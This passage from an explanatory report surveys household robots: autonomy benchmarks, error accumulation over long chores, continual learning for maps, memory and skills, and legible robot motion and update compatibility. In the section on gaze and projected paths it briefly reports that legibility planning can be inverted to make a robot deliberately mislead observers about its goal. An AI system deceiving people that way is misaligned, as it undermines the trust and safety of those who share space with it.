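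The robot needed help with longer unfamiliar tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). The researchers then used these coaching sessions to train a higher-level policy that gave the instructions itself, and it did roughly as well as the human coach. This is a promising way for an owner to teach a robot, though it moves beyond first-day performance into learning after deployment. Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure which tasks were new, because a dataset that large may contain similar movements under other names.

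Figure, by contrast, pretrained Helix 2.5 only on recordings of people, some of which it gathers through a phone app described in its *Introducing Index*. None of the three test chores made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, so the improvement from 8% to 56% did not come from large amounts of footage of those chores. The comparison is a little flattering, though, because the version without pretraining started from random numbers, while most competing models, including Figure's own previous one, start from a network already trained on images and text. The result shows that pretraining on recordings of people is far better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual starting point.

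腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes a second comparison with that previous model, Helix 02, which Figure had trained on data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much data on the chores. Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of human data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by an amount that the company could forecast very accurately. However, a smaller prediction error doesn't translate directly into finished chores, and Figure does not regard the general-purpose humanoid as a solved problem.

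### Moving around is easier than handling things

Robots that only have to get from one place to another are much further along. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, rated what autonomous robots could do in February 2026. Underwater inspection was in full commercial use, and food delivery was in paid use in small areas. None of the six household chores they rated had got beyond the laboratory:

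- Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were "validated in lab".
- Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the rubbish had "significant limits in lab".
- Cooking simple meals was at an "early research stage".

Their explanation is mostly that navigation tolerates more error than handling objects does. A robot that crosses a room 10 centimetres off its intended line will usually still arrive, but one that reaches for a glass 10 centimetres off will miss it or knock it over. Navigation also doesn't require the robot to control contact forces, such as how hard to squeeze a mug handle, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably.

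Even in manipulation, robots do well when people control the surroundings. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 98% of the time, while Figure's robots folded four towels in an unfamiliar home 62% of the time. The unfamiliar home doesn't explain the whole gap, because napkins are simpler than assorted towels and DYNA's robot didn't have to walk around.

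Several details of the survey are now out of date. Rivière and Denain had seen no robot remove a rubbish bag from an indoor bin, and very few use a kitchen appliance other than a dishwasher. π0.7 has since replaced the bag in a bin and operated an air fryer and a toaster oven. The survey also found no sign that Figure's robots could tidy places that were new to them, but they now succeed there in 40% of attempts.

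No robot has yet been shown to complete whole chores in unfamiliar homes with more than 90% reliability. A robot that could fold laundry and clean that reliably would probably find a large market, even at about $20,000. Some harder variations also remain untested, such as dried food instead of fresh, or a dishwasher that is already nearly full.

Other headline figures are much worse. In April 2026, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported from Stanford's AI Index that robots failed at about 88% of household tasks. That figure is older than Helix 2.5, and any such figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Robots would fail far more often on a list with a lot of cooking than on one limited to handling towels. Yet in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household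 challenges said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

### What home robots do without a remote operator

It is often hard to tell from a video whether a robot is acting on its own. NEO, made by the company 1X, is one of the few humanoid robots intended for ordinary homes and costs $20,000 or about $500 a month. 1X has shown it watering plants, but Rivière and Denain judged that it was probably not acting autonomously. The company has also offered an "expert mode", in which a staff member remotely operates the robot for chores it can't yet do.

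Robots outside the home also commonly combine autonomy with remote help. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, with remote operators handling many of the unusual cases. This can work well if the robot does, say, nine jobs in ten by itself. If it needs an operator for half its chores, the owner is partly paying for a person to clean remotely, which is slow. In a home, remote help also means that a stranger may look through the robot's cameras.

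In the 30-home test, Figure's robots had no remote operator, and they could recover from some mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a robot failed to grasp the last item on the floor and tried again from a different angle. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, which is slow but hardly matters if the resident is doing something else in the meantime.

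### From one action to a day of housework

Long chores are hard because errors accumulate. In January 2026, Figure showed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the job took 61 separate actions. If each action succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single failure spoils the chore, the robot finishes with probability $p^{61}$. That is 54% if each action has a 99% chance of success, and 94% if each has a 99.9% chance. To finish 99 times in 100, the robot could fail at only about one action in 6,000.

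A robot that can recover from its failures is much more likely to finish a task. If it succeeds at 99% of actions and corrects nine in ten of its failures, its effective rate is 99.9%, and it finishes the dishwasher 94% of the time with no improvement in its grasp. However, it has to notice the failure first, and some failures, such as dropping and breaking a glass, leave nothing to retry. In practice, failures also tend to cluster. If glare from a lamp makes one plate hard to see, it probably does the same to the next five, and trying again under the same lamp won't help much.

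The earlier figure of 100 errors a day is for a robot that makes 10,000 movements with a 99% success rate. At the pace of the dishwasher demonstration, that many movements would take nearly eleven hours, so the robot would be busy all day. At the same success rate, a robot that did ten chores of that length would make about six errors.

Most of these errors would be as harmless as a towel folded crooked, but some would be costly, such as a broken plate or a dishwasher that floods the kitchen. A few would be dangerous, such as a piece of glass left on the floor where the woman walks barefoot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one error in 1,000 is dangerous:

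| Success per action | 61-action chore finished | Errors in 10,000 actions a day | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 54% | 100 | One every 10 days |
| 99.9% | 94% | 10 | One every 100 days |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 1 | One every 1,000 days |

On these assumptions, a robot that finishes 94% of its chores would still do something dangerous three or four times a year, even though most owners would think it excellent. The real proportion of failures that are dangerous could be much lower or higher, and 420 attempts are too few to measure anything so rare. The proportion could also change as robots improve. Engineers can most easily remove frequent errors, and if those are mainly minor ones such as crooked towels, the success rate will rise while the number of dangerous errors barely changes.

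Some dangers don't appear in a success rate. If a robot places a full cup of hot tea at the edge of a low table as planned, the attempt counts as a success, even if a four-year-old in the room could reach the cup and be scalded.

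## How can a robot go on learning after it moves in?

A robot that can fold towels on its first day still has to adapt as the household changes. *Continual learning* is learning that continues after deployment, ideally without losing earlier skills. In the flat of the 78-year-old woman, the robot has to update a map, a memory and a set of skills. The map records where things are and which routes are open. The memory holds facts about people, such as who takes sugar. The skills, such as how to grip a wet cup, are stored in the *weights* of the policy's neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Somebody can edit or restore a line in the memory in seconds, but changing a skill may take hundreds of attempts and may damage other skills.

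### Maps that learn daily and weekly rhythms

*Curating Long-term Vector Maps* (2020) sorts what a robot sees into moving things such as people, movable things such as chairs, and lasting things such as walls. A robot can work out its position from the walls alone. It also needs to know about doors to plan a route, and these open and close all the time but often follow a pattern.

A robot that trusts only its latest view navigates badly. In *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026, though the work apparently dates from about 2019), Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues tested several map-updating rules on images from a robot that drove the same short path through a Czech park 178 times in three months. When the robot replaced its whole map on every trip, each new map inherited the small position errors of the one before, and the errors built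 up. When it never updated the map, it got lost as day turned to night. The best rule replaced only 5% of the visual landmarks per trip and predicted which ones would be visible at a given hour.

That rule uses a method called Frequency Map Enhancement, which Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues describe in *FreMEn*. For each yes-or-no fact in the map, such as whether a door is open, it stores a probability that varies with time:

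$$p(t)=p_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\cos(\omega_j t+\varphi_j)$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of the time that the door is open. Each cosine is a wave with its own frequency $\omega_j$, strength $p_j$ and starting point $\varphi_j$. Whenever the robot passes, it records whether the door is open. A Fourier transform then breaks this record down into waves and picks out the strongest. Because the robot passes at irregular times, it needs a version of the transform that can handle unevenly spaced observations.

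Suppose the woman's hall door stands open from 8 until noon on weekdays, while the carer is there. That is 20 of the week's 168 hours, so $p_0$ is 0.12. The pattern contains a daily wave of strength 0.23 that peaks at 10 in the morning, and a weekly wave of strength 0.09 that peaks on Wednesday. A model with only these two waves gives the following probabilities that the door is open:

| Time | Model | Truth |
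|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | 43% | 100% |
| Sunday, 10 a.m. | 27% | 0% |
| Wednesday, 10 p.m. | 0% (the sum is slightly negative) | 0% |

The order is right, but the model's prediction for Sunday is much too high because it adds the effects of "morning" and "midweek", when the door is likely to be open only if both apply. More waves would make the model more accurate. Krajník, Vintr and colleagues (2018) offer another solution in *Warped Hypertime Representations for Long-term Autonomy of Mobile Robots*. They wrap time round circles, such as one for the day and one for the week, and group observations that lie close together on all of them. Weekday mornings can then form their own cluster, and a minute before midnight is next to a minute after it. On several weeks of robot data, this method predicted events better than the older models they compared it with.

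All such models predict that past patterns will continue. If, after a year of morning visits, the carer switched to afternoons, a simple count eight weeks later would still show the door open on weekday mornings in 52 of 60 weeks. Giving recent weeks more weight would correct this sooner, but the robot would also forget seasonal patterns sooner.

### The STRANDS deployments

Researchers tried rhythm-based maps in working buildings during STRANDS, a European project that put mobile robots with touch screens into offices and a large care facility for older people in Vienna. In the offices the robots checked fire doors and looked for unusual events. In the care facility they guided visitors, displayed the day's menu and accompanied walking therapy. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) report the first four deployments in *The STRANDS Project*:

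| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 21 days | 21 days | 27 days | 35 days |
| Distance | 28 km | 21 km | 23 km | 44 km |
| Longest run without expert help | 7 days | 7 days | 15 days | 28 days |
| Share of permitted hours spent on tasks | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

Together the robots ran for 104 days and covered 116 kilometres. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, and another ended because a decorator switched the robot off. *3DOF Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Learned from Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robot Deployment Data* (2017) describes a later deployment at a Vienna care facility, where a robot travelled more than 87 kilometres and carried out 6,866 tasks over 19 weeks.

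The robots kept a fixed map of the walls and learned how easily they could get through each stretch of corridor by recording whether they made it and how long it took. They then planned routes that avoided places where they tended to get stuck at that time of day. In the care facility, the robot also learned where and when people used its screen. It had to divide its time between places where it expected people and places where it was unsure, since it could only learn about the uncertain places by going there. The number of successful interactions per day rose during the deployment, but there was no comparison group.

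The robots recovered from failures much less reliably than their long runs suggest. In the 2015 deployments, only 707 of 1,700 attempts to recover from navigation failures worked, and only 16 of 263 attempts to get unstuck from carpet. When something pressed the robot's bumper, the robot had to ask a person nearby to push it clear, which a frail woman living alone might not manage. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging such errors and recovery times from the start, because short trials rarely reveal the burden of maintenance.

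### Remembering people and their preferences

A rhythm model can learn when the woman drinks tea, but not that she wants it in the blue mug. In July 2026, *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* introduced PHILIA, assistant software that keeps such facts in ordinary text files. One set of files holds lasting preferences and instructions, and another holds dated notes on each day.

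In one demonstration, a user tells PHILIA that he usually has sandwiches and espresso for breakfast, and the assistant saves this to a file. When he later makes a related request, the assistant searches its files, reads only the relevant lines and combines them with what the robot's cameras show. It then sends the robot a structured request. Before the robot moves, the software checks that the user is authorised, that the robot is ready and, where necessary, that somebody has confirmed the action.

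Separate software on the robot controls its movements, partly for speed. In the developers' measurements, a typical exchange in which the assistant used a robot took 25 seconds, far too slow to steady a tilting cup. The memory files are readable, so a relative could open them, find "two sugars" and correct it, which nobody can do with a fact stored in a network's weights.

The breakfast demonstration shows that a stored preference can affect which object a robot picks up. The developers report no success rate for it, and the user stated his preference outright, so the robot did not have to infer it. In another demonstration, a user asked for food that Chinese people usually eat at breakfast, and the robot put corn on a tray. The developers call this "preference-aware reasoning", but the robot was using general knowledge about a country, which would be the same in every household. They leave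 long-term reliability and permissions for several users to future work.

Those permissions would matter within a week in the example household. The woman wants her chocolate biscuits on the low table, and the carer wants them in the cupboard because of the dog. If the newest instruction replaces the old one, the biscuits will end up wherever the last person to speak wanted them. A better memory would record who said what, about whom, when, and whether it was a wish or a safety rule. If a four-year-old says "Grandma has two sugars", the robot can treat that as useful evidence, but it should still go by what Grandma says herself. The woman could decide how she has her own tea, while anyone could add a safety restriction and only she and the carer together could lift one. People should choose the ranking openly, since a robot that inferred it from behaviour would probably favour whoever gives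 the most orders.

A robot can also learn a false lesson from accurate observations. If the woman leaves her toast uneaten for a week because she has a cold, the robot may conclude that she dislikes toast and stop making it. After that, it can't discover its mistake by watching her at breakfast, because she has no toast to eat. It would be safer for the robot to store the conclusion as a guess with a date, ask her before acting on it, and let it expire.

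### Learning a skill without losing another

Suppose the robot now has to learn to fill the dog's water bowl. If engineers train its policy only on recordings of that job, they adjust the weights until the errors on those recordings are small. Some of those weights also control how firmly the robot holds a teacup, and this training doesn't penalise changes to that grip. A network can lose an old skill almost completely in this way, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

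One remedy is to make important weights expensive to change. In a method called *elastic weight consolidation*, engineers minimise

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The first term is the error on the new job. In the second, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ before the new training, $F_i$ estimates how much the old jobs depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect them. With $\lambda=1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the total if $F_i$ is 100, but only 0.005 if $F_i$ is 1. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that hardly affect the teacup skill. However, the estimates $F_i$ are only reliable near the old values, and after many jobs so many weights may be strongly protected that the network can learn little more.

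The other common remedy is *rehearsal*, which mixes old recordings with the new ones, so that if the robot's grip on the teacup gets worse, the error shows up during training. It is simple and doesn't require an estimate for every weight. But somebody has to keep the old recordings, which may show the inside of the woman's home, and choose which skills to rehearse. A random sample could easily miss a rare but vital skill, such as stopping when she cries out.

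Physical Intelligence avoids part of the problem with a model that learns from its own attempts. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes training a separate specialist for each job from the same general model, so learning to make coffee can't make the laundry specialist worse. To improve a specialist, the team starts again from the general model and trains on all the data gathered so far for that job, because building on the specialist's last version could let errors accumulate. The drawbacks are that every job needs its own set of weights and that the general model learns nothing from the specialists.

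### Learning from attempts and corrections

A policy that only imitates people rarely outperforms them. π\*0.6 addresses this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well.

The robot starts with a policy trained on demonstrations and attempts the job. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. The *advantage* of a short run of actions is then

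$$A=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where each step costs one point ($r_k=-1$) and $V$ is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. Say that a robot is folding a shirt with 60 steps to go. If the prediction ten steps later is 40, the advantage is $-10-40+60=10$, so those actions went better than expected. If the robot has dropped the shirt and the prediction is 90, the advantage is −40.

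Engineers label each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, then train the policy on all the actions and their labels. In use, the robot always runs the policy with the positive label. Like the quality scores in π0.7, these labels let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying them.

This more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour for two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failures. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

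The method can also correct a specific recurring mistake. From one starting position, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues call this relatively little data, which is true for a laboratory. But if the woman's robot folded five shirts a day, 1,200 attempts would take about eight months, and somebody would have to judge every shirt and lay out the next one.

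Human corrections are also harder to trust in a home. Amin and colleagues always label them as positive, which is reasonable if experts make them. PHILIA's developers don't assume that a correction is good, and inspect the recordings before training on them. This more cautious approach is clearly the right one for a home, where the person who grabs the robot's arm may be a carer correcting a mistake or a young child who wants what the robot is holding.

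More recent work tries to improve one policy at many jobs at once. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. One retrains the policy on its own successes. The other two train a *critic*, a network that scores possible actions. In the simpler version, the policy proposes several movements and the robot performs the one the critic rates highest, while the policy's weights stay fixed. The other version retrains the policy to produce movements the critic rates highly, and it performed best of the three. As the training tasks became more varied, both uses of a critic prevented forgetting and improved performance on tasks outside the training set, whereas retraining on successes did not. A single household may not supply enough variety for this, because it repeats the same few dozen jobs.

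### Practising where people live

All of these methods need some attempts to fail. A spilled espresso in a laboratory takes a minute to clean up, but a failed attempt to hand tea to a 78-year-old woman can put her in hospital. Learning also slightly changes the robot after it has been tested and she has got used to it, so it may need to be approved again and may no longer behave as she expects.

A robot can practise in simulation, where a dropped cup harms nobody. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, developers now supplement recorded demonstrations with simulation and robots' own attempts. But practising with a simulated hand teaches a robot little about how a particular person's grip is weakening, and a simulator will include the gold-rimmed cup only if somebody adds it.

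Robots can also learn from each other's attempts. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that improves a shared policy using attempts from up to 96 robots. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of what the robot saw just before the failure and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did next. On a phone-packaging job, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, with failures falling from 25 to 2 in 120 trials per test. The robots tested had not contributed any data. After the initial training, people no longer had to demonstrate or correct movements, but they still judged every attempt and reset the scene.

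If a fleet of 96 robots pooled what they learned, each could need only about 13 of the 1,200 shirts. Pooling suits skills that every home needs, such as gripping a wet glass. It is a poor way to learn the woman's own habits, because averaging 96 households produces the kind of generic knowledge that Kuehn and colleagues complain about. It would also spread a mistake to every home at once, and may require sending recordings out of the flat. It would be sensible for the robot to learn grips from the fleet and keep her preferences in its local memory.

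The remaining option is to restrict what the robot may try at home. Researchers often express this as maximising expected success while keeping expected harm below some limit $d$. But the robot must then estimate the harm of actions it has never tried, and expected harm can be low even when an action could, in rare cases, cause a terrible injury. Firm prohibitions are therefore a useful addition. The robot might experiment freely with the order in which it folds towels, but never with hot drinks or knives, and never when the child is in the room. The STRANDS robots worked under a simple version of this, with routes confined to known good areas and "no go" zones marked on the map. Their experiments with visiting times also carried little risk, since the worst likely result was a wasted trip.

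A critic that chooses among a policy's own proposals is similarly cautious, because the robot only takes actions the policy suggested. Amin and colleagues' robot mostly repeats the actions it already rates best, with some random variation. They list this limited exploration as a weakness, but it seems more like an advantage in an occupied flat.

In *Beyond Tasks*, Menik and Jayalath (2026) suggest studying continual learning in robot pets first. People already praise and correct pets and expect them to be a little unpredictable, and a pet doesn't need to handle objects precisely. The proposal is untested, but the reasoning is good as long as the pet is too small and light to knock anyone over.

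### Does continual learning assume a fixed problem?

Kuehn and colleagues doubt that better learning algorithms will be enough. They argue that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward structure, and that continual learning limits forgetting but doesn't enable a robot to reason about "unknown unknowns", things nobody thought to consider.

The T-shirt experiment shows that a robot can adjust to a new standard, so the first half of the objection is too strong if it denies this. Amin and colleagues made the definition of success stricter, and the robot adapted. But people decided that the collar mattered and rewrote the test. The robot had no way of discovering this itself. Korniak and colleagues likewise expect improvement to carry over only to tasks related to those in training, and call generalisation to arbitrary tasks unrealistic.

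A text memory helps more than reinforcement learning with the new rules that came with the dog. The woman can say "we have a dog now, so never leave chocolate on the low table", and an assistant like PHILIA could store the rule at once, without any failed attempts. A language model might even suggest the rule without being told. A robot with both a text memory and learned skills is less confined to a fixed problem than a robot with only one of them, but somebody still has to mention the dog, or the robot has to recognise that the dog's arrival matters.

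The objection is strongest when applied to the woman's growing frailty. The robot has handed her a full cup hundreds of times, and each handover will count as a success until she drops one. More practice would only make the robot faster at a movement that is becoming dangerous. Kuehn and colleagues recommend evolutionary algorithms, which keep a varied collection of behaviours and let people steer the selection, so that a robot doesn't settle on a single habit. This could produce a better handover, such as a half-full mug with two handles, but the robot would have to try different handovers on a frail person. It would be simpler for the carer to check the woman's grip every month and tell the robot when to change.

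## Can people predict a robot that keeps changing?

A robot that adapts how it hands a cup to a woman with a weakening grip helps only if she can tell where the cup will arrive. She can predict this from what the robot has done before and from how it is moving now. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) treats these as separate influences on how people see a robot they supervise. When a robot keeps learning, its past behavior becomes less useful for predicting what it will do, so people have to rely more on its current movement.

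### Predictable and legible movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that moving as people expect can conflict with making intentions clear. A robot's motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and with confidence.

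Suppose the woman asks for the blue mug, which stands near the gold-rimmed cup. If the arm goes straight to the mug, its motion is predictable to her. The carer, who walked in after the request, may not know for a second or two which one the robot is reaching for. If the arm first swings out on the mug's side, the carer will know sooner, but the woman may find the detour odd. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People write more clearly for others than in their own diaries, where a friend would expect messy handwriting.

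To turn this into a calculation, they assume that observers expect efficient movement. Each path $\xi$ has a cost $C$, such as its length, and the most predictable path is the cheapest. Once the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's belief that it is heading for goal $G$ is

$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

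Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought $G$ was before seeing the movement. The fraction compares the best route to $G$ that includes the movement so far with the best route from the start. It is small when the movement so far would be a detour on the way to $G$.

Say that the mug and the cup are both 60 centimetres in front of the hand, the mug 15 centimetres to the right and the cup 15 centimetres to the left. Each 5 centimetres of travel costs one unit, and the observer has no prior reason to favour either. The hand starts equally far from both, and its path so far is the same whichever it is going to, so only the remaining distances matter. The table gives the belief once the hand is 20 centimetres forward:

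| Position of the hand | Distance left to mug | Distance left to cup | Belief that the goal is the mug | Extra travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm to the right (the straight path) | 41.2 cm | 44.7 cm | 67% | none |
| 12 cm to the right | 40.1 cm | 48.3 cm | 84% | 1.6 cm |
| 40 cm to the right | 47.2 cm | 68.0 cm | 98% | 30 cm |

To plan a legible path, the robot maximises an observer's average belief in its true goal over the whole movement, giving more weight to the early part. A detour of less than 2 centimetres makes the goal much clearer.

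The last row is less convincing. A person who saw the hand veer 40 centimetres to the side would probably wonder whether it was heading for either goal, but the formula only includes the goals on its list. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the path may depart from the expected one. In the paper's studies, legibility rose within this limit, but beyond it people became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

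An observer's prior knowledge can matter more than the robot's path. If the carer knows that nobody uses the gold-rimmed cup and gives it only a 5% chance of being the target, the straight path already makes her 97% sure the robot is going for the mug. A visitor who doesn't know this needs the exaggerated movement more.

There are other ways to calculate legible motion. *Through the Clutter* (2024), a study of legible arm movement among many objects, cites a comparison of ten methods in which one by Bodden and others performed best. Vision-language-action models don't calculate legibility, so their movements are presumably about as legible as those in the human demonstrations they imitate. An engineer could still use the formula to choose among several movements that such a model proposes.

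### What happened when people worked beside the robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were faster. But the whole task did not take significantly less time, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were well apart, the legible path had no advantage.

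The worst results came from *functional* movement, which reaches the goal without hitting anything but may wander on the way. The researchers had picked the least legible of several such paths, so functional movement may usually be less confusing than it was here. Some people saw intentions in the wandering. One thought the robot was searching, and another said it "tricked me".

People also rated the legible movement as more predictable, even though it was less direct. When 16 other people watched videos without having to guess a goal, they chose the direct path as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. An owner's answer about whether a robot is predictable may therefore mainly reflect how easy it is to work with.

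The formula only helps if the robot conveys the right goal. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can usually see that it is heading for the other end, but doesn't know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people repeatedly walk past an oncoming robot in a hallway. They measured how long before the closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance. This was 1.2 to 1.6 seconds when the robot signalled its passing side, 0.3 seconds when it gave no deliberate signal, and 0.1 seconds when it signalled its destination.

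Some of that benefit may have come from the robot getting out of the way. It did 18 to 23% of the avoiding when it signalled a side, 14% with no signal and 9% when it signalled its destination. The researchers added both measures after the study because a direct question about how quickly people could tell where the robot was going had shown no difference.

They then tested 45 more people, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. People still walked more smoothly with the two side-signalling methods that were retested, though only one was clearly better than no signal. Their ratings of the robots no longer differed. This is encouraging for a home, where nobody watches the robot all day. But the participants were in their early twenties on average, and a frail woman carrying a cup may need more than a second and a half to step aside.

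Legible movement can also reveal a robot's mistake in time for a person to correct it. In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers the person's goal and helps. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), movement that showed the inferred goal reduced people's effort by 27% with a real arm and 47% in simulation. People could hand over control sooner when they saw that the robot had inferred the right goal.

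### Gaze, lights, speech and projected paths

Movement needs no extra hardware, but it can only show a goal once the robot has begun to move. Other signals can come earlier, and each has its own weakness at home:

- A turn of the head can indicate the next object before the arm moves. But the cameras in the head also have to look wherever the software needs them, so a glance at the door to check the robot's position may look like a plan to leave.
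- A coloured light is visible across a room, but people have to learn what it means. The carer could do that in a morning, but the four-year-old might not and the dog won't.
- Speech can give a reason as well as a goal. It is no use to someone who has taken out her hearing aid, and few people would put up with a robot that announced every movement.
- A path projected on the floor shows exactly where the robot will drive. It is hard to see in sunlight and doesn't show where the arm will go.

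Any of these signals can do harm if it is wrong. If an update changes the robot's route but the projector still draws the old one, the woman may step into the robot's path. She would have been safer with no projection, because she would have watched the robot.

A robot could also mislead people on purpose. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. In principle, a designer only has to replace the true goal in the calculation with a false one. This seems unlikely with a robot that fetches cups. A household is much more likely to encounter signals that are out of date.

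### How well people learn a robot's movements

If robots can't always be legible, people might learn their habits, as they learn a flatmate's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested this in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, using videos of a robot reaching for a bottle on a table. Twenty-five people chose which of three movements they expected in each of several situations, both before and after watching 13 examples. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

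| Kind of movement | Correct before the examples | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly natural | 62% | 77% |
| Less natural (more shoulder, less wrist) | 34% | 48% |

People did improve, but only modestly, considering that they were trying to learn one simple task. They did not improve for bottles in places outside the examples. Watching 21 or 29 examples of the less natural movement was no better than watching 13.

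In a further test, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while still feeling confident that its arm would not hit them. Watching the examples gave them only partial knowledge of how the arm would move, but it made them bold enough to stand 19 centimetres closer on average, and half of them were closer than was safe. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable movement might sometimes be safer because it makes people less likely to trust the robot in this way, though 16 people are too few to settle that.

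A changing robot makes this worse. After six months, the woman may know exactly where to stand while the robot unloads the dishwasher. If it then learns a quicker way to swing the plates out, its elbow may pass through the spot where she stands.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

A person's *mental model* of a robot is their picture of what it can do and when it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied how updates to AI advisers affect such models. In software, an update is *backward compatible* if older programs still work with it. They apply the idea to people, so that an update is compatible with a user if everything she rightly trusted the old version to do still works. As developers can rarely check each user's mental model, they also define a score for the update as a whole:

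$$\text{compatibility}=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose that the robot's old software handles 90 of 100 kinds of request and the new software handles 92, but eight that used to work now fail:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeded | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Old version failed | 10 | 0 | 10 |
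| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 82/90, or 0.91. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise an improvement, but the woman will see the robot get worse. She stopped making the ten hopeless requests long ago, so for the requests she still makes, success falls from 100% to 91%. She won't discover the ten new abilities unless somebody mentions them. It also matters which eight requests fail, because failing to water the orchid is a nuisance, but failing to bring her morning pills could be dangerous.

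Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of such updates with an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice lost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. At first, a player who always accepted the advice would have broken even on average, so players could profit only by learning when the AI failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Players earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than players whose AI had stayed at 80%.

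Ordinary training also tends to produce incompatible updates. For three prediction problems, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second was more accurate every time, yet it correctly handled only 40 to 76% of the cases that the first had got right. They propose adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version handled correctly. With a penalty weight of 1, each of these errors counts double. They found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could require a larger loss.

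The game involved no robot, and the errors in it followed a simple rule that players could learn in a few dozen rounds. A home robot's failures are less regular, so the woman's mental model would be vaguer and an update might contradict less of it. But a compatibility score based on completed requests would miss some changes that matter with a robot. If the robot used to offer tea from her left and now offers it from her right, it succeeds both times and scores a perfect 1, but she may knock the cup over. Developers would need to compare how the robot moves before and after an update, as well as whether it finishes the job.

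### A robot that either leads or follows

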